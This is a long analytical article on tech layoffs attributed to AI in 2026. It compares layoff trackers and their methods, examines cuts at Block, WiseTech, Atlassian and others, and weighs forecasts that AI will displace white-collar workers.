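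The sector labels can also mislead. Block is mainly a payments business, so "fintech" would describe the third row better than "crypto". WiseTech sells software to logistics companies, so its 2,000 layoffs could equally be counted under cloud and business software. According to Business Today, Amazon's cuts included its cloud and advertising divisions as well as retail, so many of the layoffs in the e-commerce row may have been outside e-commerce.

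### What kind of work the employees did

Neither tracker published a count by occupation. Such a count would help to test claims that AI replaced workers, because in early 2026 AI was much better at writing code and answering customers' questions than at running a chip factory or managing engineers. US layoff notices can list job titles, but they don't cover staff in other countries, and disclosures by companies and the press are patchy.

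| Company | Layoffs | Work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 25,254 | No breakdown |
| Amazon | 16,000 | Corporate jobs, including cloud, retail and advertising |
| ams OSRAM | 2,000 | Includes chip and lamp production |
| Ericsson | 1,900 | Undecided when announced |
| ASML | 1,700 | Mostly managers in technology and IT |
| Meta | 1,500 of 2,200 | Virtual reality and metaverse projects |
| Autodesk | 1,000 | Mainly product development and corporate functions |
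| Salesforce | 1,000 | Sales, marketing and support |

Salesforce's support staff and Autodesk's product developers did work that AI tools could plausibly take over, at least in part. The cuts at ams OSRAM and ASML are much harder to explain that way. Oracle and Amazon together account for more than half of the layoffs, but the descriptions of their cuts are too broad to show how many programmers, managers or salespeople lost their jobs.

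RationalFX wrote in February that even high-level roles were "no longer immune", citing one senior AI director among 6,000 job cuts at Microsoft. ASML's plan is better evidence that senior jobs were at risk, since Bloomberg Law's *ASML Plans to Cut 1,700 Jobs to Reduce Management Layers* (2026) describes the cuts as largely managerial. But ASML was removing those managers because it thought it had too many.

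The type of work cut at Meta may have affected which layoffs TradingPlatforms linked to AI. It linked 900 of the company's 2,400 layoffs to AI. The other 1,500 match the number cut from the virtual reality division, so it apparently didn't link those to AI, even though Meta was moving money from virtual reality to AI and other areas.

### Why every Australian layoff counted as AI-linked

RationalFX linked all 4,450 Australian layoffs to AI and called this "a pattern not replicated in any other country in the dataset". The total comes from four companies: WiseTech (2,000), Atlassian (1,600), Telstra (650) and Envato (200), a marketplace for digital designs. WiseTech and Atlassian, both software companies, account for 81% of the layoffs. WiseTech, Atlassian and Telstra all presented their cuts as part of a move toward AI.

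Australia's 100% share is weak evidence about the country as a whole because it comes from only four employers. Their management teams gave similar explanations, or RationalFX read them in similar ways, and one different explanation or reading would have brought the share below 100%. Singapore came close to 100% because one company on RationalFX's March list of AI-linked layoffs, the home design platform Livspace, accounts for 1,000 of its 1,196 cuts. The Australian cuts also slowed, with TradingPlatforms' total rising only from 4,450 in mid-April to 4,491 in late June.

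The large European cuts went almost entirely the other way. Compare the Cloud gives TradingPlatforms' AI-linked total for Europe up to July as 1,367, made up of 680 in the Netherlands, 247 in the UK and 440 in Germany, Ireland and Denmark. These add up exactly, which leaves nothing for Sweden or Austria, and the Dutch figure consists of layoffs at the travel company lastminute.com and the search software company Elastic. TradingPlatforms therefore attributed none of the 5,600 cuts at ams OSRAM, Ericsson and ASML to AI. (The worldwide figures in the same article don't add up as neatly, so they deserve less trust.)

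The companies' explanations support that decision. Ericsson wanted to lower its costs, and Eurofound's *Ericsson, Internal restructuring in World* (2026) describes a market with low growth and rising costs. Ericsson had already cut around 5,000 positions worldwide over the previous year. ams OSRAM wanted to save €200 million a year by 2028 after another annual loss. It was moving established products to Asia, and demand for its halogen lamps was shrinking. It had also agreed to sell a sensor business to the German chipmaker Infineon for €570 million to strengthen its balance sheet. The sale moved about 230 employees to Infineon, reducing ams OSRAM's headcount without layoffs.

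ASML announced its job cuts on the same day as record results, and the Dutch union CNV asked why a company planning to expand needed to lose staff. ASML said growth had made it slow. Engineers had complained of spending too much time on process, so the company proposed to assign most of them to a single product and remove some of the leadership roles that coordinated work across projects. Its letter to staff doesn't mention AI as a reason.

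But AI was good for business at both chip companies. Demand for AI chips was raising demand for ASML's machines, and Kamper named data center connections among the markets where ams OSRAM hoped to grow. TradingPlatforms even wrote that ASML had cut jobs "to free resources for AI-driven chip equipment development". That description would have made ASML's layoffs AI-linked by the same reasoning applied to Oracle's. TradingPlatforms didn't label them that way, which seems right given what ASML told its employees.

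### Smaller employers in Asia and Israel

The reasons for the cuts in Asia are less well documented. Business Today reports that Livspace cut about 12% of its staff while trying to become an "AI-native" organization. It describes the company as based in Bengaluru, but RationalFX lists it under Singapore. Counting Livspace under India would leave Singapore with only 196 layoffs. Most of those were probably at the cryptocurrency exchange Crypto.com, which tied its March cuts to the use of AI across the company.

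RationalFX recorded 1,620 layoffs at six Indian companies, including the online retailer Flipkart, the electric scooter maker Ola Electric and the outsourcing company HGS. Flipkart asked about 300 people to leave as part of its annual performance review. Many companies make such cuts every year, and layoff trackers usually don't hear about them. In its release, RationalFX gave no reasons for the cuts at Ola Electric and HGS.

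For Israel, it listed 1,539 layoffs at seven companies in cybersecurity, gaming and AI development, again without giving reasons. A survey of employers makes these cuts look less unusual. The Israel Innovation Authority's *High Tech Employment Survey* (2026) found that companies laid off an average of 2.8% of their employees in the first half of 2026, while another 4.3% resigned and new hires equaled 8% of staff. On average, companies therefore hired slightly more people than they lost, and the agency saw no significant change in turnover.

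The survey also suggests that trackers miss most Israeli layoffs. TradingPlatforms had counted 3,286 by late June. That would be 2.8% of a workforce of about 117,000, but Israel's high-tech industry employs several times as many people. Part of the gap arises because the survey includes Israeli subsidiaries of foreign companies, whose layoffs a tracker would assign to the country where the company is headquartered. The rest is probably small rounds of layoffs that never appeared on the American sites where trackers get their data.

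## Other counts of the quarter and of the months after it

Several other organizations were counting layoffs in early 2026. Layoffs.fyi, a website that Roger Lee created, and the job portal TrueUp keep running totals of tech layoffs worldwide. RationalFX uses both as sources. TradingPlatforms publishes reports much like RationalFX's. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help dismissed staff find new work, counts announced job cuts in every American industry and has recorded AI as a reason for cuts since 2023.

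| Count | Coverage | Sources | Unit | First-quarter total | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RationalFX | Tech companies worldwide | TrueUp, Layoffs.fyi, TechCrunch, WARN notices | Announced layoff | 78,557 | 47.9% |
| TradingPlatforms | Tech companies worldwide | The same four | Announced layoff | 80,117 | 47.5% |
| Layoffs.fyi | Tech companies worldwide | Companies and the press | Employee laid off | 66,000 to 88,000 | – |
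| TrueUp | Tech companies worldwide | Reported layoffs | Person affected, in any occupation | – | – |
| Challenger, tech only | US-based employers | Announcements, state notices, filings | Planned job cut | 52,050 | at most 53% |
| Challenger, all industries | US-based employers | Announcements, state notices, filings | Planned job cut | 217,362 | 12.7% |

Layoffs.fyi's count for the first quarter can be estimated at about 66,000 to 88,000. *Tech layoffs cross 1 lakh in 2026 so far* (IANS, 2026) gave the site's total for 2026 as 116,739 in early June, including 28,889 in May and over 46,000 in March. Subtracting the May cuts from the total gives the maximum, and adding Amazon's and Block's cuts to the March figure gives the minimum.

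Layoffs.fyi usually counts far fewer layoffs than RationalFX. It recorded 122,606 for 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *Tech Layoffs In 2026 Have Already Overtaken Last Year's Toll* (2026), almost exactly half of RationalFX's total. RationalFX's broad definition of technology and looser counting probably explain part of the difference.

Unlike RationalFX, the site also has a written rule for its AI tag. Lee's *AI Layoffs Tracker* includes any layoff that the company or the press attributed to AI, whether to pay for AI investment, to replace people, or to respond to "AI-driven market disruption". The last reason goes beyond replacement, anticipatory cuts and reallocation, because a company that loses customers to an AI product could qualify without using AI or spending anything on it.

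### Challenger's method

Challenger bases its report on company announcements and on mass layoff data from state labor departments. Its count of job cuts includes more than layoffs. CME Group (2026) notes that a job cut may be an unfilled or planned opening that the employer has dropped. Challenger also includes some people who accept early retirement offers.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas assigns each cut to one reason, the one the employer gives. In its *Layoffs Rise 25% to 60,620 in March* (2026), the cuts listed under 21 reasons for the first quarter add up exactly to the total of 217,362. This prevents double counting, but it leaves no way to record mixed causes. If a company blames both AI and weak sales for 1,000 cuts, Challenger has to choose one reason or divide the cuts between them. Fox Business' *July layoffs drop to lowest level in 2 years, Challenger says* reported that the firm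 acknowledged ambiguity in what counts as an AI-related cut. The AI category also covers more than replacing workers with AI. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, said in the March report that companies were "shifting budgets toward AI investments at the expense of jobs".

Challenger put another 1,353 cuts in the quarter in a separate category for other automation. RationalFX, which counts AI and workflow automation together, would probably have classed those cuts as AI-linked, but including them would raise Challenger's AI share by less than one percentage point.

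Employers cited AI for 15,341 cuts in March, more than for any other reason, but AI ranked fifth for the quarter, with 27,645. Founder Reports' *AI Layoffs by Company* (2026) gives 4,680 for February, which leaves 7,624 for January. January had by far the most total cuts, and employers mostly gave reasons other than AI for them. Loss of a contract, for example, accounted for 31,817 cuts over the quarter but only 401 in March.

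Challenger counted fewer than 8,000 AI cuts across all employers in January, so it, like RationalFX, didn't attribute most of Amazon's 16,000 cuts to AI.

Challenger also made a mistake in its March report, which put AI cuts since 2023 at 107,094. Its later totals imply 99,470. The difference of 7,624 equals January's figure, so the firm probably counted January twice.

### Why 13% and 47.9% are compatible

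Challenger's 13% is a share of job cuts in all industries, while RationalFX's percentage is a share of tech layoffs, so the two can't be compared directly. If tech companies had made all 27,645 of Challenger's AI cuts, AI would account for 53% of its 52,050 tech cuts. The true share must be lower, because some of the AI cuts were in other industries. Chemical companies, for example, announced 4,874 cuts in the quarter, and Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) for April named AI as the main reason they gave. Challenger's figures are still consistent with a tech share close to RationalFX's.

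RationalFX counted 59,510 layoffs at American tech companies, and Challenger counted 52,050. These totals are also similar, but largely by coincidence, because each count includes a very large employer that the other mostly or entirely leaves out.

Challenger noted that Oracle had not released a total for its layoffs, but RationalFX seems to have used a bank's estimate. Challenger wrote that its March tech figure of 18,720 came mainly from the computer maker Dell, which had reported a smaller workforce in its annual filing. DIGIT (2026) put Dell's reduction at 11,000. If Challenger used that number, Oracle and all other tech companies account for at most 7,720 of the cuts in its March figure.

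Dell is missing from RationalFX's list of the ten largest layoffs, where 11,000 would have put it third. *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* (Helhoski and VanderKnyff, 2026) dates Dell's disclosure to March 16, two weeks before the count closed, so RationalFX could have known about it.

There is a good argument for leaving Dell out. Its fiscal year ends around the end of January, so most of the reduction in the filing happened in 2025, and the figure is a change in headcount, not a count of layoffs. DIGIT's description of the 11,000 as cuts made "so far this year" is therefore misleading. But RationalFX had counted a planned headcount change at Intel as layoffs the year before, so it wasn't following a consistent rule. Including Dell would have raised its total to 89,557 and made the AI-linked share 42% if Dell's cuts weren't tagged as AI-linked, or 54% if they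 were.

| | RationalFX, US companies | Challenger, tech |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 59,510 | 52,050 |
| Without Oracle | 34,256 | at least 44,330 |
| Without Dell | 59,510 | about 41,050 |

(The table assumes that RationalFX didn't count Dell at all and that Challenger counted all 11,000 cuts.)

Dell may also be the reason AI came first in March. Only two of Challenger's reasons had enough cuts that month to include Dell's roughly 11,000, AI with 15,341 and closings with 13,931. Unless Challenger split Dell's cuts between reasons, they were counted under one of those two, and a companywide reduction doesn't fit well under closings. Without Dell, AI would have had about 4,300 cuts and ranked below closings, restructuring, economic conditions and cost-cutting. This is an inference from the totals, but it's a reason to be careful with the headline that AI had become the leading cause of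 job cuts in March.

### TradingPlatforms is not an independent check

TradingPlatforms' April figures agree closely with RationalFX's, but the two firms almost certainly share data, so the agreement does little to confirm either count. Oman Observer's April article has the same 25,254 layoffs at Oracle, a composite figure that two researchers would be unlikely to reach separately. It also has the same figures for Sweden (1,938), Singapore (1,196) and the UK (1,050).

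The wording is similar too. The February release that African Eye Report reproduced says a post-pandemic correction became a structural shift "in how technology companies operate". TradingPlatforms' April text makes the same point in the same order and ends the sentence with the same phrase. One firm may have copied the other, or the same people may have written for both.

The totals differ slightly, mostly because the counts cover different dates. TradingPlatforms said its 80,117 layoffs came from the first three months of the year and projected 301,471 for all of 2026. That projection equals 80,117 × 365/97, and the 97th day of the year was April 7. So the count apparently ran a week past the end of the quarter, and the firm used RationalFX's formula to project the annual total.

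By July, the AI-linked count had reached 90,065 of 160,377 layoffs, or 56.2%, according to Oman Observer. Much of this increase came from reclassifying earlier layoffs as AI-linked. In April, Amazon was not among TradingPlatforms' ten companies with the most AI-linked cuts, so it can't have had more than tenth-placed Telstra's 650. In July it was second, with 17,094. Amazon had made 16,000 of those cuts in January, and HR Dive reported that TradingPlatforms had counted only 600 more Amazon cuts by late June.

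If Amazon had not been tagged, the July share would have been 45.5%, slightly below April's. The increase between the two published percentages came from reclassifying Amazon, so it is not evidence that AI was responsible for a growing share of tech layoffs.

The July breakdown is also inconsistent. TradingPlatforms attributed 51,076 AI-linked layoffs to the United States, but its four largest entries, Oracle, Amazon, Cognizant and Meta, are all American companies and total 68,248. The list includes 15,000 layoffs at Cognizant, whose chief AI officer had told Nikkei that AI was sometimes a scapegoat.

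### Challenger's AI count from April to November

Challenger's monthly figures are more useful for following the rest of the year, because the firm publishes them regularly under the same categories.

| Period in 2026 | All cuts | Attributed to AI | AI share | Tech cuts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 108,435 | 7,624 | 7% | 22,291 |
| February | 48,307 | 4,680 | 10% | 11,039 |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% | 18,720 |
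| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% | 33,361 |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% | 38,242 |
| June and July | about 79,000 | 24,999 | 32% | 25,370 |
| August to October | about 140,000 | 8,688 | 6% | 22,478 |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% | 6,949 |

The total attributed to AI reached 112,713 by the end of July, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026), and 142,393 by the end of November.

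Employers attributed more job cuts to AI in May than in any other month since Challenger began tracking it as a reason, Fox Business' *AI remains top reason for US job cuts for third straight month* reported. Tech companies were the main ones citing AI. They announced 38,242 cuts in May, their most since August 2024, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026).

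According to Layoffs.fyi data for May, Meta was cutting 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people. TechSpot's *Tech layoffs have already passed 100,000 in 2026* (2026) called this the largest of that month's layoffs. PayPal planned to eliminate about 4,760 jobs and Cisco 4,000. Cloudflare, Intuit and Coinbase also made cuts. If Challenger attributed all the cuts at Meta, PayPal and Cisco to AI, they made up about 43% of the May figure. Meta and Cisco were both moving resources into AI, so a good part of the peak looks like reallocation.

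By October, employers blamed AI for only 1,265 cuts, or 3% of the total. *U.S. Companies Announce Fewest October Job Cuts in Three Years* (Bramwell, 2026) reported that total cuts were the lowest for any October since 2023. But fewer layoffs don't explain the whole decline in AI attributions, because employers announced about 47,000 cuts a month from August to October, up from about 40,000 a month in June and July. Between those periods, tech cuts fell by about 40%, while cuts attributed to AI fell by more than three-quarters.

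Cuts attributed to AI rose to 20,992 in November, and different employers were citing it. Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026) named the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble (P&G) and the insurer Allstate. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, a monthly record for the industry, and consumer products companies announced 16,807. Tech companies announced 6,949 cuts for any reason, so at least two-thirds of the AI cuts came from other industries.

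P&G was probably behind most of the November return. It said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Its headquarters are in Ohio, where announced cuts rose from 1,380 in November 2025 to 15,790 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Challenger lists a cut under the location of the layoff or of the company's headquarters, so P&G's plan would explain both the Ohio figure and the consumer products total. The AI total of 20,992 is hard to reach without consumer products, because tech companies and insurers would account for only 12,660 of those cuts even if they had all blamed AI.

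### What so uneven a series can show

The monthly count can't directly measure how much work AI is taking over, because AI tools did not get worse between May and October and companies did not stop using them.

AI could be causing layoffs even if the count is uneven. Companies tend to dismiss people in rounds, often after a budget review. If AI takes over 1% of a company's work every month for a year, the company may cut no jobs for 11 months and then lay off 12% of its staff. These rounds would mostly average out across thousands of employers of similar size, but Challenger's AI count depends on a few very large rounds. For example, Block's 4,000 layoffs would make up most of the February figure if Challenger attributed them to AI.

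Challenger records a plan in the month it becomes public, which makes the series even more uneven. Dell's March entry covered a year that had mostly passed. PayPal expected its cuts to take two to three years, and P&G's run to 2030. If P&G's plan involves 15,000 jobs, spreading them evenly over four years would give about 310 a month, too few to change any month's total much.

The low number of cuts attributed to AI from August to October is harder to explain by timing alone, because employers were still making cuts and mostly gave other reasons for them. Perhaps the large companies that wanted to reorganize around AI had already done so by July, or perhaps companies had become less willing to name AI after months of criticism for doing so. The totals are consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, the count depends as much on companies' willingness to name AI as on what happens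 at work.

Adding up the months removes some of this noise. From January to November, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, compared with 54,694 in the same months of 2025, although total cuts fell by 41%, largely because the federal government had made very large cuts in 2025. The increase is too large to come from one or two employers, so it's good evidence that companies blamed AI much more often in 2026. But more than half of the 142,393 came from March to May, so a rate calculated in early June would have been far too high for the full year.

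### How the projection turned out

RationalFX's projection of 318,592 tech layoffs for 2026 was almost certainly too high. The best comparison is with TrueUp, the source RationalFX started from, which had counted 196,349 by October 23, according to *Tech Layoffs 2026* (Gonzales, TechRepublic, 2026). To match the projection, TrueUp would have had to record about 122,000 more people in the last 69 days of the year. That is about 1,770 a day, compared with an average of 663 a day until then.

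At that average, TrueUp's count would reach about 242,000 by the end of the year, close to the alternative projection of 241,427, which counts Oracle's layoffs only once. The match is partly luck, since nobody had included the large cuts in the spring and the autumn was quieter, but it was clearly a mistake to assume that Oracle's layoffs would repeat every 90 days.

The result is similar for Challenger's tech series. Applying RationalFX's formula to Challenger's first-quarter count produces 211,000 cuts for the year. The total through November was 178,450, and reaching 211,000 would take more than 32,000 cuts in December, over four times as many as in November. The formula overshot even though April and May each had more cuts than any month in the first quarter.

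RationalFX's expectation that 2026 would be worse than 2025 was better supported. Its projection implied an increase of 30% over its own 2025 total. Challenger's count of tech cuts through November was up 16% on a year earlier. By September 2, Layoffs.fyi had counted 123,305 layoffs at 289 companies, more than its total for all of 2025. That count included close to 21,000 layoffs at Oracle, in line with the fall in headcount in the company's annual filing, and 11,000 at Dell. The Layoffs.fyi total had risen by only about 6,600 since early June, although Microsoft alone had announced around 4,800 cuts in July. The site may have lowered its figure for Oracle during the summer, which would have offset some of the new layoffs in the total.

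## The view that AI is replacing tech workers

Some employers avoided linking their layoffs directly to AI in early 2026, but Jack Dorsey told shareholders that AI was the reason Block could manage with 40% fewer people. The Australian companies WiseTech Global, Atlassian and Telstra also linked their cuts to AI. These four companies account for 8,250 layoffs in RationalFX's count, or two-thirds of those it linked to AI outside Oracle. Their layoffs are the most obvious possible cases of AI replacing workers, but even if AI had taken over the work of all 8,250 people, they would make up only 10.5% of the 78,557 layoffs.

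### Block

On February 26, 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. In Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*, he wrote that AI tools had "changed what it means to build and run a company" and that a much smaller team using them "can do more and do it better". He added that Block was already seeing this internally.

Block was doing well at the time. Its gross profit (revenue minus direct costs) rose 17% to $10.36 billion in 2025, and its operating income was $1.71 billion. It also spent $2.3 billion that year buying back its own shares, according to its prepared earnings call remarks. Block didn't need to dismiss 4,000 people to pay for AI tools, so reallocation is a weaker explanation here than at Oracle.

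Block had been using its own AI agent, goose, for about 18 months. Goose uses large language models for tasks such as drafting emails and running routine workflows. Amrita Ahuja, Block's chief financial and operating officer, said on the call that production code shipped per engineer had risen by more than 40% since September. She also described a model for assessing lending risk that would once have taken a full quarter to build and now took a fraction of that time, as Estrada reported in *Block's CFO explains the AI leaps over 18 months* (2026).

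These examples are good evidence that AI was doing engineering work, but a 40% gain doesn't make up for a 40% cut. If engineers left in the same proportion as everyone else, each remaining engineer would have to produce 67% more to keep output the same (1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67). The 40% gain had already happened by February, so the 67% would have to be in addition to it.

Block was relying partly on tools it hadn't finished. Ahuja told investors that some of its automation projects were nearly complete and others "earlier in their maturity", and told Estrada that the remaining employees would have more work in the near term. Dorsey wrote in his letter that Block would now build an AI model to "fully orchestrate the company's operations". Such a model would take over coordination that managers do. Dorsey also said the layoffs were meant to remove a chain of command that slowed information down, according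 to Qué!'s *Jack Dorsey despidos* (2026). Block may not have needed some of those managers even without AI.

Dorsey and other executives tried new AI models over the December holidays and were impressed. They then asked how few people Block would need to keep its services running, satisfy regulators, and meet its growth commitments while rebuilding the company around AI. Burleigh's *Twitter cofounder Jack Dorsey breaks down his thought process* (2026) recounts that they went from exploring the idea to carrying it out within three weeks. That left little time to check whether AI can do the work of 4,000 people in many different jobs. Dorsey said they had kept some spare staff in case of mistakes, and admitted to making some. By mid-March Block had rehired about four people, one of whom blamed a "clerical error" for the layoff, according to Business Today's *Jack Dorsey-led Block rehires a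 few laid-off employees* (2026). So few rehires out of 4,000 layoffs don't show that the plan was failing.

The evidence for replacement became stronger after the cuts. Block's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in May, reports that by mid-April production code changes per engineer were more than 2.5 times January's level. If Block dismissed 40% of its engineers, the loss of less productive engineers can't explain the whole increase. Even if those dismissed had never changed a line of code, the average would have risen by only 67%, so the remaining engineers must have been making more changes than before. With 40% fewer engineers, the total number of changes would still have been about 50% higher than in January.

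A code change can be anything from a corrected typo to a new product, and AI tools may split work into smaller changes, so customers didn't necessarily get 50% more. Block also reported that the rate of incidents following a code change fell more than 40% from the previous quarter, but with so many more changes, the number of incidents may not have fallen. Still, overstaffing could explain how Block kept up its output with fewer engineers, but not such a large increase in changes. Some of the engineering cuts look like replacement, and much of the rest of the February round looks anticipatory.

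Block's financial results are less informative. Gross profit rose 22% in the third quarter, while spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. 商傳媒's *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026), a Taiwanese report, took this as a sign that AI was making up for the dismissed staff. But 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributed a 92% rise in adjusted operating income almost entirely to lending through Cash App, Block's consumer payments app. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, also credited steady consumer spending. Block kept growing for two quarters with far fewer people, but the results don't show what AI contributed.

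Ahuja's preferred measure, gross profit per employee, has a similar problem. Ahuja replied to people who thought Block was just correcting its earlier over-hiring that this figure had doubled from about $500,000 in 2019 to $1 million in 2025 and should reach about $2 million in 2026. Most of the forecast increase for 2026 comes from the layoffs. If Block had kept 10,000 employees, its forecast gross profit of $12.2 billion would have been $1.22 million per employee.

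On November 4 Block began another round of cuts in customer operations, risk operations, and learning and content. Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, quotes an internal message about "using better tools to handle routine tasks". The message didn't mention AI specifically, and Block hasn't disclosed how many people the cuts affected. In February Dorsey had argued for a single large cut because repeated rounds damage morale and trust. But if AI tools keep taking over tasks, a company should expect more than one round. The November message comes closer to describing replacement than most of February's explanation did, because it refers to tasks the tools would handle.

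### WiseTech, Atlassian and Telstra

WiseTech Global makes software for freight and customs. Its *WTC reaffirms FY26 guidance & accelerates AI transformation* (2026) announced about 2,000 job cuts over the two financial years to June 2027. The cuts would start in product development and customer service, reducing those teams by up to half. WiseTech's chief executive, Zubin Appoo, said that "the era of manually writing code as the core act of engineering is over". AAP, an Australian news agency, reported that the cuts would focus on roles where WiseTech had already seen AI dramatically improve efficiency. Appoo denied that the company was halving its capacity, arguing that AI agents would more than replace the human capacity it cut.

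This claim of replacement is as direct as Dorsey's, but WiseTech's announcement includes no measurement of how much work AI was doing. WiseTech reported 1,060 product enhancements in the second half of 2025 without saying whether AI contributed to them. It listed higher productivity in software development among the benefits it *expected* from AI, and promised to "continue to monitor the future benefits of AI" for headcount. Most of the 2,000 cuts are therefore better described as anticipatory. Customer service may be an exception, since Kalkine reported that Appoo expected half the workers there to go, but it gave no figure for how many customer requests AI could resolve.

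WiseTech was also absorbing e2open, an American software company it had bought in August 2025, and the job cuts covered e2open's staff. Mergers usually leave some jobs duplicated. In January, well ahead of schedule, WiseTech had reached its target of $50 million in annual savings from the merger, but the new cuts could still have included jobs that the merger had made unnecessary.

Atlassian's explanation was more guarded. In March its chief executive, Mike Cannon-Brookes, told staff that the company would cut about 1,600 jobs. *Atlassian Cuts 10 Percent Of Workforce As AI Reshapes Software* (Carey, 2026) quotes him as writing that "it would be disingenuous to pretend" that AI had no effect. AI was changing which skills Atlassian needed and how many people it needed for some kinds of work, according to *Atlassian axes more than 1,000 employees as AI reshapes roles* (B2B News, 2026).

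Atlassian wanted a different mix of skills as well as fewer people. Startup News' *Atlassian Cuts 1,600 Jobs to Self-Fund AI and Enterprise Push* also describes the cuts as a way to pay for AI and for sales to large companies. Cannon-Brookes mentioned that Atlassian's AI product, Rovo, had passed five million monthly users, but that figure measures customers' use of AI, not how much work it saves Atlassian's own staff. The layoffs look like a mixture of reallocation and anticipatory cuts, and the case that AI replaced workers is much weaker than at Block.

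Telstra's cuts are the hardest to classify. The company presented its 650 cuts as part of a move toward AI, and RationalFX tagged them as AI-related on that basis. But a company can move toward AI before the tools work, or use savings from other areas to hire for it. Without a list of tasks that AI had taken over, "anticipatory" is the safer label, though it is still a guess.

### Why programmers and support staff would come first

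There are good technical reasons to expect AI to reach these jobs before most others. A computer can test whether a program works, so an AI coding agent can write a change, run the tests, read the error messages and try again without waiting for a person. AI developers can use similar tests in training, rewarding a model when its code passes. There is no comparably quick test for a business strategy or a sales meeting. Models can also learn from a huge amount of public code.

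Customer support suits AI for different reasons. Many customers ask the same questions, the company has records of earlier answers, and staff can take over when a request is unusual or the customer is unhappy. A mistake can still be expensive, particularly at a payments company, but an AI system can reduce the number of people needed without handling every case.

Software companies can also adopt these tools quickly, because their work is already on computers and they employ people who can connect the tools to it. Block made this argument in its May filing. Its staff mostly work remotely, so its decisions, code and designs are already recorded in a form that AI can read. A lamp factory would have much more trouble giving an AI system the same access to its work.

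These reasons apply to companies like Block and WiseTech, but they don't justify explaining layoffs across the whole tech industry the same way. The University of Sydney's *Tech companies are blaming massive layoffs on AI* (March 2026) described the disruption as real in specific parts of the labor market but often overstated in scale.

### How much code AI writes

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at some leading companies, a change that people who dismiss the replacement view sometimes underrate. But the share of work AI does without help is much smaller.

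In early February, Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström said that the company's top developers "have not written a single line of code" in 2026, DL News reported. His statement covered only about five weeks and only the top developers, who were still directing the AI.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...*).

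Block's figure for April is similar. Its internal tool, Builderbot, was making 15% of production code changes almost autonomously, with people making only the final decision to release them. The two percentages don't show whether Block was ahead, because the definitions differ and DeepMind may have counted human approval differently. Still, even companies with strong reasons to automate apparently needed people for around 85% to 90% of changes.

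"Needed a human" could mean, though, that an engineer spent a day helping an AI agent with one difficult change, or just two minutes correcting its plan. If most of the 88% needed only a couple of minutes, one engineer could supervise as much code as several used to write. The percentage alone is therefore consistent with large job losses or with none.

### Whether a smaller team can do the rest

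The usual objection to the replacement view is that programmers do much more than write code. They find out what users need, decide what to build, learn how an old system works, review one another's changes and respond when something breaks. Dorsey accepts part of this objection, writing in August that "AI will make software creation abundant" while judgment, trust and depth of understanding would become scarce (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

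The objection limits how many jobs AI can replace, but it doesn't rule out large cuts. Suppose writing code takes a fraction *f* of a team's time and AI makes it *s* times faster. The time needed for the same work falls from 1 to (1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*. With *f* at 40%, doubling the speed of coding saves 20% of the team's time. Making coding instantaneous saves 40%, which happens to be the size of Block's cut. The company would then need fewer people even if AI did none of the remaining work, because 60 programmers working on it full time can do what 100 programmers did in 60% of their time.

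Reviewing AI's code also takes time. If the team in this example spent 10% of its original hours checking what AI wrote, the largest possible saving would fall from 40% to 30%. But smaller teams need less coordination. Ten people form 45 pairs who may need to keep each other informed, while six people form only 15. Dorsey also relied on this when he credited the gains at Block to AI tools "paired with smaller and flatter teams", in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

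The reply is strongest when a company wants about the same amount of software as before. If cheaper software leads companies to want much more of it, they may keep their programmers or hire others. In October 2025, Cannon-Brookes argued that technology creation was "not output-bound" and predicted that Atlassian would employ more engineers in five years, according to The Next Web's *Atlassian is cutting 1,600 jobs and replacing its CTO*. Atlassian's cuts five months later are some evidence against this view, but they don't refute a five-year forecast.

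DeepMind's report also gives the objection some support. DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its overall AI progress, even with AI writing most of the code, which suggests that something other than coding was limiting that progress. But AI research depends heavily on computing power and experiments, so a payments company could gain more from AI coding.

The reply shows that cuts like Block's are possible, but not that a particular company has cut the right number of people. Employees also know different things, so sixty people may have enough hours to do the remaining work but include nobody who understands the old billing system.

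### Forecasts of wider displacement

The best-known forecast came from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to 10–20%. He repeated the warning about entry-level jobs, with the same time range, in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. The range he gave in the interview runs until May 2030, so it's too early to call the forecast wrong. Studies of early-career employment test it better than layoff counts, which miss jobs lost through reduced hiring.

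Others expected faster change. Fortune reported in February 2026 that Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, expected widespread displacement of white-collar workers in 12 to 18 months. The same month, Dorsey predicted that most companies would reach Block's conclusion and make "similar structural changes" within a year.

Dorsey's forecast is the closest to its deadline and looks likely to fail. By Challenger's count, US employers attributed 142,393 job cuts to AI from January to November. If most companies had made cuts on anything like Block's scale, the number would be in the millions. Dorsey could still be right about where companies are heading but wrong about how soon they'll get there, especially since many write little software and would take longer to reorganize.

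All three executives also work for companies that sell AI. Anthropic and Microsoft sell it to employers, and Block has started selling its internal AI tools through a platform called Builderlab. The executives know more than most people about what the tools can do, so their forecasts deserve attention. But their companies benefit if employers believe that AI can already do their staff's work.

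## The view that AI is a scapegoat

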